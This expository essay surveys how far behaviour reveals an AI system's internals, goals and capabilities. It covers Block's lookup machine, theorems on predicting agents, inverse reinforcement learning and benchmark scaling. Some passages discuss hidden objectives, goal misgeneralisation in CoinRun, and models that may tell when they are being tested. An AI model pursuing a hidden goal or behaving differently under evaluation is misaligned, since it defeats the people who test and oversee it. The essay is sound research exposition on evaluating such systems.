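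The lemma is consistent with the parity example, in which all the tests agreed and the machines still differed, because arrows can depend on internal states. Suppose the objects are machines, and an arrow from one machine to another matches each state of the first with a state of the second in a way that respects inputs and displays. There is an arrow from the four-state counter to the parity checker, which sends 0 and 2 to E and 1 and 3 to O. There is no arrow back. It would have to send E to 0 or 2, but two 1s return the checker to E and move the counter from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. Using the parity checker as a probe therefore separates the two machines, as the lemma requires. But somebody who has only the input keys and the display cannot find out whether such an arrow exists, because that depends on the machines' states, so the lemma recovers a machine's internal structure only if the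 relations already involve that structure.

In *Universal Imitation Games*, Mahadevan (2024) applies the lemma to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden participants and must identify the machine. He generalises the game to other kinds of interaction, such as deciding whether a person or an AI system wrote a computer program. He treats the participants as objects in a category and the arrows as "measurement probes". If the participants do not change during the game, the judge can solve the game by checking whether their full collections of arrows are isomorphic, or nearly so.

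Real testing meets few of the conditions for this solution. The lemma requires the arrows from every object, and the proof for 12 used 12 itself as a probe. To do the same, a tester would need a copy of the unknown participant among the test equipment. Real testers have a modest list of prompts and samples of the answers, from which they can only estimate the relations. Participants also often change, since developers update their products and some systems learn from their users. Mahadevan treats games with changing participants separately, using different mathematics.

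A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose the category. If the arrows are typed questions and answers, participants are isomorphic when typed questions cannot tell them apart, though they may differ in every other way. Mahadevan's framework allows the relation between two objects to be a distance, which suits evaluators better than a simple yes or no. A tester could then ask how far apart two systems are on a given set of probes.

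### A machine that looks up its answers

Few people would care whether a parity checker has two states or four, but they might care if the property were intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could give the same response to everything anyone might ask, even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason.

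Block first improves the behavioural definition he wants to refute. Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test would make the test infallible, but people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Defining intelligence as a disposition to answer sensibly removes the need for a judge, but excludes an intelligent system that chooses to act stupid. Block therefore defines it as a capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

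He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only a limited number of letters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It will answer sensibly for an hour, and a list of longer conversations would cover a longer test. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

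In Moore's terms, this machine is about as far from the smallest one as possible, because it keeps a separate entry for every history, even when two histories require the same responses to all later inputs. A table giving the parity of every string of up to 20 inputs would have 2,097,151 entries, while the parity checker has two states.

One objection to Block is that, by his reasoning, every computer's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He replies that programmers who give a machine general ways to learn and solve problems do not think of its answers themselves, whereas if the table-searching machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Another objection is that he has given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, a chess player who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once until we learn that he is copying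 each grandmaster's moves to the other board. We withdraw our praise without feeling that the words we used to praise him have changed their meaning.

Block also denies that intelligence must come from processes like ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made good films, he argues, it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument requires only that one kind of process not count as intelligent. It leaves open which kinds do, and he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks.

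### Too big to build

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the judge has only 100 possible remarks at each of 50 turns, which is a huge underestimate. There are then $10^{100}$ ways for the judge's side of the conversation to go, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. This restores much of the value of behaviour as evidence, because any system of realistic size that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It does not refute Block's claim about what intelligence is, because a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

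Size matters in the same way for addition. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model with billions of weights could in principle store all their sums. There are $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any current model to store their sums. Reliable answers to randomly chosen ten-digit sums are therefore good evidence against a complete table, while perfect three-digit scores are not. But the model could still be combining many partial rules, each covering a range of cases, instead of using one general method.

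*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour, so we would not need to look inside it. Block himself considers one possible fault, that a machine with an old list cannot discuss this week's news, but points out that an intelligent castaway could not do so either. This kind of reply must name a fault in the conversation that no intelligent speaker could share and that the programmers could not remove by writing a better list.

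Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, defends a behavioural account without claiming to define intelligence. He wants an account that researchers on animals, people and machines can share, so it must not favour any species, origin or internal mechanism. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in many kinds of circumstances), flexible (changing suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed, and adaptive (changing suitably in light of past interactions). A chess computer such as Deep Blue is too narrow to qualify.

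Block's machine would probably do well by these standards during its hour of conversation. It can even adapt to earlier remarks, since its search always uses the whole conversation so far. Coelho Mollo does not deny this, but he says that such machines are impossible under the laws of nature, doubts that our intuitions about them deserve much weight, and expects any practical account to fail in contrived cases. He also grants that behaviour is not enough to identify intelligence in a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, so we have to rely on other grounds, such as what kind of creature the person is.

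The two positions are compatible. Block is right that identical answers do not show how a system produced them, but Coelho Mollo is also right that this seldom matters when researchers are choosing which systems to study. Coelho Mollo treats a system's internal workings as the next thing to investigate. He suggests that highly general and flexible behaviour may depend on internal representations that a system can store, reuse and combine in new ways, though he thinks this explains only some kinds of intelligence.

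### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block's machine is imaginary, but researchers can build small neural networks and record their behaviour completely. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that each draw a single picture. The input is the position of a pixel (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre), and the output is the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is the network's entire behavioural profile. The activation of each unit inside the network, recorded at every pixel, also forms an image, which shows what that unit contributes.

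One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software then made the next generation by altering the networks that produced them, sometimes adding new units or connections. Nobody set a target. Over many generations, visitors found a symmetrical shape, then something like a face, and eventually a skull.

Kumar and colleagues made the other network by first rearranging the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then kept this architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the network to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The resulting image looks the same as the original.

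The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its output layer. Its hidden units produce irregular patches, often with fine patterns that look nothing like a skull.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, every weight they changed distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately when one procedure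 could draw both, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

The trained network might be just as orderly, but with its order spread across combinations of units, so that looking at single units hides it. This is a reasonable worry, since the choice of internal coordinates is partly a convention. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once in random directions, which does not favour single units, and found the same contrast. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match on every observation but differ once someone intervenes on them.

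The comparison covers only three pictures, and the researchers chose which weight changes to display, though they published the full set. Training on one fixed picture also does not require a network to encode symmetry as a rule, whereas the Picbreeder network descended from networks that drew other symmetrical things and were chosen by people who like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce better organisation, but they did not test this. They do not blame gradient descent alone, because earlier work had found signs of the same disorder when an evolutionary method similar to Picbreeder's was given a fixed target.

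Even so, the skulls are a real counterpart to the parity machines, and they show why hidden differences can matter in practice. The two networks have the same profile as long as their weights stay fixed, but retraining changes them. The record of how a network draws this face does not include how well it would learn to draw a different one. Recording that would require a new kind of test, in which the developer retrains copies of the network and compares what they can do afterwards.

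Kumar and colleagues think that large language models may have the same flaw. When asked how many things there are among 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered nine all three times. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten all three times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for adding stationery and animals. Six answers are weak evidence, though, and a single adding procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers could also have produced them. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. They point out that further training may have merged two procedures into one, or may have corrected the faulty one and left them separate. More questions of the same kind would not settle this, because GPT-4 would answer correctly in either case. Researchers might settle it by teaching the model a new method of adding with examples about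 pencils only, then checking whether it uses that method for chickens.

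## What behaviour in some environments reveals about others

Evaluators see a system in only some environments and have to predict what it will do in others. They usually assume that the new environments resemble the old ones. Several recent theorems show how much they can infer without that assumption about an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Some show that competent behaviour in a familiar environment can be consistent with any next choice the agent might make. Others show that a capable enough agent's choices reveal a detailed model of its world.

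### A medical AI and a second drug

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure $Z$ is also 0 or 1. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI learns this, so it picks treatment 1 if it has to choose one treatment for everybody. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

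The answer depends on how the AI models the effect of blood pressure on the outcome. Bellot and colleagues represent the AI's model as a *structural causal model*, in which a function computes each observed variable from other observed variables and hidden factors, and the hidden factors have a probability distribution. They represent an intervention such as the second drug by replacing the function for $Z$ with the constant 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

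In the example, a hidden factor sorts patients into five equally common types. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in training and then under two possible models of what happens when the drug fixes $Z$ at 1.

| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Works in training | Works with $Z$ fixed at 1, model A | Works with $Z$ fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
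| 2 | 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. Under model A, treatment 0 works for 20% of patients on the second drug and treatment 1 works for 80%. Under model B, treatment 0 works for 80% of them and treatment 1 for 40%. An AI with model A will keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0. No amount of data from the original kind of patient would show which model the AI has.

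### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can still say in such a case. Their main assumption is that the AI is *grounded* in the training environment: for every decision, the probabilities of outcomes in its model match those in the real environment. They also assume that the AI picks whatever has the highest expected utility under its own model, that it knows what has changed, and that the observer can see the utility (here $Y$). The record must include some cases of every decision.

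An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be the best one under any model that fits the record of the AI's behaviour. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

In the medical example, 40% of patients have $Z=1$ anyway, so fixing $Z$ at 1 changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half, which is 20% of all patients. The record contains nothing about how the other 60% would respond with $Z$ at 1. The AI's expected success rate on the second drug could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and anything from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. Write $\Delta_{1>0}$ for the preference gap, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0. Then

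$$\Delta_{1>0} \ge 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \Delta_{0>1} \ge 0.2 - 1 = -0.8.$$

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lower bound is above zero. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the AI is not even weakly predictable. The record still rules out some possibilities, since without it both lower bounds would be $-1$.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. Suppose an intervention fixes $Z$ at $z$, and the AI sees some context $c$, such as a patient's age. When the AI takes decision $d$ in training, let $k_d$ be the probability that a case has both context $c$ and $Z=z$, let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $u_d$ be the probability that $Z$ has some other value. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

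$$\frac{m_d\,k_d}{k_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,k_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest utility that a grounded AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the inequality fails for every $d$, there are two grounded models such that $d^*$ is worse under one but not under the other, as with models A and B.

When there is no context, both denominators equal 1. Let $p$ be the share of training cases that had $Z=z$ anyway, and let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of $d$ and $d^*$ in those cases. The condition becomes

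$$p(a-b) > 1-p.$$

Even if $d$ always works in those cases and $d^*$ never does, $p$ must be more than one half. With the medical example's success rates of 1 and 0.5, $p$ must be more than two-thirds, but it is only 0.4. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how often training resembled the new situation.

The formula uses only the outcomes of each decision, not how often the AI chose each treatment. If the AI is grounded, as assumed, these facts about the environment are also facts about its model, so the bounds are the same for every grounded AI with this utility. Bellot and colleagues use "model" to mean a mathematical description that tracks the AI's behaviour, and make no claim about how the AI works inside. What their observer fails to learn from one part of the behavioural profile is therefore another part of that profile.

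### What narrows the range

If the AI is also grounded in other environments, the observer can use whichever one gives the tightest bound for each decision. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and the AI's training included a trial that fixed only diet. The trial shows how patients respond to part of the change, so less remains unknown. Knowledge about causes also helps, and the bounds in the medical example become strictly tighter if a recorded variable accounts for whatever else links blood pressure to the outcome.

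A milder change can be harder to predict than a drastic one. Bellot and colleagues compare two changes from training, where 40% of patients have $Z=1$. The share rises to 90% in a group of older patients and to 100% among patients on the second drug. The lower bounds are looser for the older patients, as this table shows.

| What the observer knows | Lower bound on $\Delta_{1>0}$ | Lower bound on $\Delta_{0>1}$ |
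|---|---|---|
| AI is grounded; a drug fixes $Z$ at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI is grounded; 90% of patients have $Z=1$, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| AI is grounded; something unspecified about $Z$ has changed | −1 | −1 |

The drug changes only blood pressure. With the older patients, the observer knows how common $Z=1$ is but not why, and the cause may also affect other things. Some of the looseness may come from the proof, since Bellot and colleagues say that their bound for this case is not the best possible. That explanation does not apply to the last row, where the AI learns only that the mechanism behind $Z$ has changed, and no record from training rules out any decision. For an evaluator, a precise description of how deployment will differ from testing can matter more than keeping the difference small.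 Such a description is hard to give when the difference is that a model can tell it is being tested.

### Beliefs about harm and fairness

The paper's introduction claims that nobody can infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an AI believes its decisions to be. Its theorems support this for fairness, but not entirely for harm.

A decision harms a patient, on the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, if the patient would have done better under the alternative. In training, treatment 0 fails for 60% of patients and treatment 1 works for 60%. These two groups must share at least 20% of patients and can share at most 60%. A grounded AI must therefore believe that giving everyone treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 would harm between 20% and 60% of them. (The inequality printed as Theorem 6 gives 0 to 40% here, but it does not match the paper's definition of harm. When both treatments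 always work, it puts the harm at 100%.)

A decision is fair to a person if the expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another sex. Suppose a decision works for 40% of women. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded AI might believe it would have worked for none of these women had they been men, or for all of them. The fairness gap, which is the difference between the two success rates, could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.6. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so we can never infer from the record that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. Beliefs about harm are easier to infer because harm compares two treatments and the record includes the success rate of each, whereas no ordinary record includes how a decision would have worked for women had they been men.

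### From robustness to a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proves a result that sounds like the opposite. It shows that an agent's decisions can reveal the causal structure of its environment, including variables that the agent never observes.

The agent makes good decisions after a very wide range of changes to its environment. It is told what has changed but cannot retrain. The changes are *local interventions*, which apply a fixed rule to one variable regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. A tester can also mix interventions, applying one with probability $q$ and another the rest of the time. If the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, then in almost all environments the tester can work out which of the variables that affect the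 utility cause which others, and with what probabilities.

The method is to look for the mixture at which the agent's decision flips. The medical AI gives a simple illustration. Suppose it has model B, and a fraction $q$ of patients take the second drug, but the AI does not know which ones. Treatment 1 is better by 0.2 for patients without the drug and worse by 0.4 for patients with it, so its overall advantage is

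$$0.2(1-q) - 0.4q.$$

This reaches zero at $q = 1/3$. A tester who knows the 0.2 from training and sees the AI switch treatments at one-third can calculate the −0.4 that the training record did not determine. An AI with model A would never switch, so the tester would need to mix in a different change that favours treatment 0. Richens and Everitt use many such switches to recover the whole model.

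If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, though the tester may miss weak causal links. The phrase "almost all environments" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

The assumption about competence is much more demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had some other treatment, and who must make good decisions immediately, without experimenting. A good doctor can do this for some treatments, but the theorem requires it for every local change to every relevant variable, and for every mixture of these changes. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a narrower set of changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. They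 also assume that the agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the utility, which excludes a robot that moves things around. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A *world model* is an approximation of all these probabilities.

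The agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that a tester can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

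$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. With a failure rate of 90%, the error is at most 0.20 at depth 101, so even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

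The extraction procedure offers the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a tester wants to learn this figure from a robot's choices. The tester gives the robot the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these alternatives. With $r=6$, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time, so a perfect robot chooses that. With $r=7$, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot switches. From this switch alone, the tester can infer that the button works between about 64% and 74% of the time. More presses would narrow the range.

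The behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate goals reveals nothing in this way. A robot choosing the action most likely to open a door right now has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all one-step goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Later proofs relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance over the bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that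 choosing at random does not prevent an agent from revealing a model if its failure rate is below one half.

These theorems show only a limited amount about an agent's internals. Richens and colleagues say their result proves that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the same test, just as Block's table-searching machine would pass for an intelligent speaker. The weights must contain the information because they produce the policy, but the theorem does not show where or in what form. Two networks with the same policy contain the same world model in this sense, even if one is as disorderly inside as the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull.

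Confirming a low failure rate can also be hard in practice, because the tester has to know the best possible success rate for each goal, which usually requires already knowing how the environment works. This isn't a problem in a game or simulator, but in an open-ended setting the tester would have to assume the agent is competent before extracting anything from it.

### Why the results are compatible

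The two groups of results assume different amounts of competence. Bellot and colleagues assume that the medical AI understands one environment. Richens and Everitt assume that their agent decides well in every altered version of its environment, which for the medical AI would include the one with the second drug. An observer who could assume this could easily predict what the AI would do. If model A were true of real patients, the AI would prescribe treatment 1 to those on the second drug, since treatment 0 would be a serious mistake. Richens and Everitt's assumption therefore already includes the behaviour that the observer wanted to predict.

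Bellot and colleagues list both world-model theorems as reasons to expect a capable agent to have a world model. They also show that the agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal which model it has.

An agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in an old one. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one causes the other. In the medical case, an agent can therefore achieve every goal in its usual environment without knowing whether blood pressure affects recovery or recovery affects blood pressure. That difference matters once a drug holds blood pressure at a set level.

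Nayebi finds a further limit that fits the result about fairness. A tester who recovers exactly what follows each action on average still cannot, in general, determine what would have followed a different action on the same occasion. When the agent sees only part of the state, its choices may not reveal the hidden transition probabilities either, because different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour. For this case, Nayebi proves the weaker result that the agent's memory must distinguish any histories that clearly call for different bets.

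### One policy, many goals

These results mostly assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, which is often what people most want to find out. Richens and colleagues describe how one can try to work out the environment, the goal or the policy from the other two. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and their own method finds the environment from a policy and its goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* finds the goal, in the form of a reward function that scores outcomes, from the environment and the policy.

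This last problem rarely has a unique answer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. In the medical example, prescribing treatment 1 to everyone fits both the goal of curing patients and the goal of selling as much of treatment 1 as possible. Testing in more environments can separate these goals. If treatment 0 clearly works better for some patients, only an AI with the first goal will switch them to it. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an observer can fully determine the reward function only by seeing optimal behaviour in several environments.

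Even then, the observer has to assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that without some such assumption, an observer cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes by its behaviour, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. For example, an AI might want patients to stay ill but always pick the treatment that is worst for this purpose. In every environment, it would prescribe the same treatment as a competent, well-meaning AI, so any real difference between the two would have to be inside them.

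Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2019. A system's *behavioural objective* is the goal it appears to pursue, or the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would find. A *mesa-objective* is a goal that a trained system represents internally and uses to search through possible actions. An observer can ascribe a behavioural objective even to a system that represents no goal and so has no mesa-objective.

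Bellot and colleagues allow for a hidden objective in the medical example. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, and whenever the recorded measure shows that a patient is well, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds on the preference gaps then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the recorded measure at all, both bounds fall to −1, and the record is useless for prediction.

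### The coin at the end of the level

An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when it stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic experiment, which used the video game CoinRun. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers placed coins at random, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

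The training record fitted "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, just as the medical record fitted models A and B. Moving the coin separated these two goals, but not "reach the end" from "keep going right". The experiment corrected the researchers' view of the agents' behavioural objective, but it left open whether the agents had a mesa-objective, a goal represented internally, since a network might simply link each screen to a button.

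*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that standard training, which rewards a high average score, can let such goals survive when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the coin is somewhere else in only one level in a thousand, and every level is worth the same, an agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. An agent that ignores the coin falls far short on the rare levels, so it cannot do well by this standard. The paper proves that approximately meeting the standard protects against the problem, but the training levels must still include some where the coin is elsewhere.

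Evaluators can also use what they know about how an agent was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, aiming to predict an agent's behaviour from its training. Knowing how systems were trained can help distinguish those whose records look alike. If a hospital knew that its AI had also trained successfully on patients taking the second drug, it could treat that environment as one in which the AI is grounded, and predict the AI's choice from how well each treatment works there.

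## How capability evaluations separate the system from the test

Evaluators who measure capabilities want a number that describes the model and still holds when the questions change. But a raw test score depends on the designer's mix of questions, as GPT-3's addition scores showed. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) lists four scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. All four benchmarks are presented as tests of reasoning. The average score is 56%, or 70% without OlymMATH Hard.

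Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Somebody dips eight indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several marked tubes of unknown liquid. Five of the eight react, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The number is somewhat informative, because hotter tea would usually score higher. But a different set of indicators would give a different number, and nobody could use either number to work out whether the tea would melt a candle.

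### One level, two averages

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives the test taker and the question separate numbers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's level, a single number representing everything about the system that matters to the test. The question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply the probability of success falls as difficulty rises above the test taker's level. When $\theta = b$, the probability of success is 50%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to tendencies, which can be too strong as well as too weak.

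Suppose every question has $a = 1.5$. Half the questions on an easy test have difficulty −1 and half have difficulty 0. On a hard test, the difficulties are 1 and 2. The table gives the expected scores, in percent, of two invented models.

| Model | $b=-1$ | $b=0$ | Easy test | $b=1$ | $b=2$ | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($\theta = 1$) | 95.3 | 81.8 | 88.5 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
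| B ($\theta = 0$) | 81.8 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 11.5 |

Model A has the same level on both tests, although its average scores are very different. A tester who knows the difficulties can calculate that level from either score, since $\theta = 1$ is the only level that gives 88.5% on the easy test and the only one that gives 34.1% on the hard test. If A had taken only the hard test and B only the easy one, B would lead by 32 points on a leaderboard of raw scores, but the formula would still rank A higher.

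A real model can also score very differently on two tests and still have a single capability value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, a capability value of 141.96. A table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* shows that the model scored 78% on a mock version of a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

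The formula makes some strong assumptions. It treats whatever the test measures as one quantity, so a model that is better on one question must be at least as good on all the others. It also lets the probability of success fall towards zero, although a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right. Evaluators must find $a$ and $b$ for the questions before they can estimate $\theta$ from a score, and they do this in two different ways.

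### Estimating difficulty from many models

The first way is to estimate everything at once from the results of many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr).$$

This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

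The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect them. It can also compare tests this way. If one model has taken tests X and Y, and another has taken Y and Z, their scores on Y show which model is stronger and by how much. Their scores on X and Z then show which of those two tests is harder. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer to ensure enough overlap.

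The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the current scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

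The same difference on the scale can mean different changes in expected score on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. If a model's value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A press release could therefore make the same improvement look modest or dramatic, depending on which benchmark it reported.

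The predictions fit well for such a simple method, accounting for 71% of the variation on average across the benchmarks for which Ho and colleagues had more than 25 scores. The errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

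A model's capability score depends somewhat on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculating each model's capability from its software or mathematics scores alone. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test taker four abilities instead of one. One reason is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single ordering by difficulty works for both.

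Ho and colleagues point out that the method has another weakness because it uses benchmark averages instead of answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered any new questions.

### Capability and difficulty, each defined by the other

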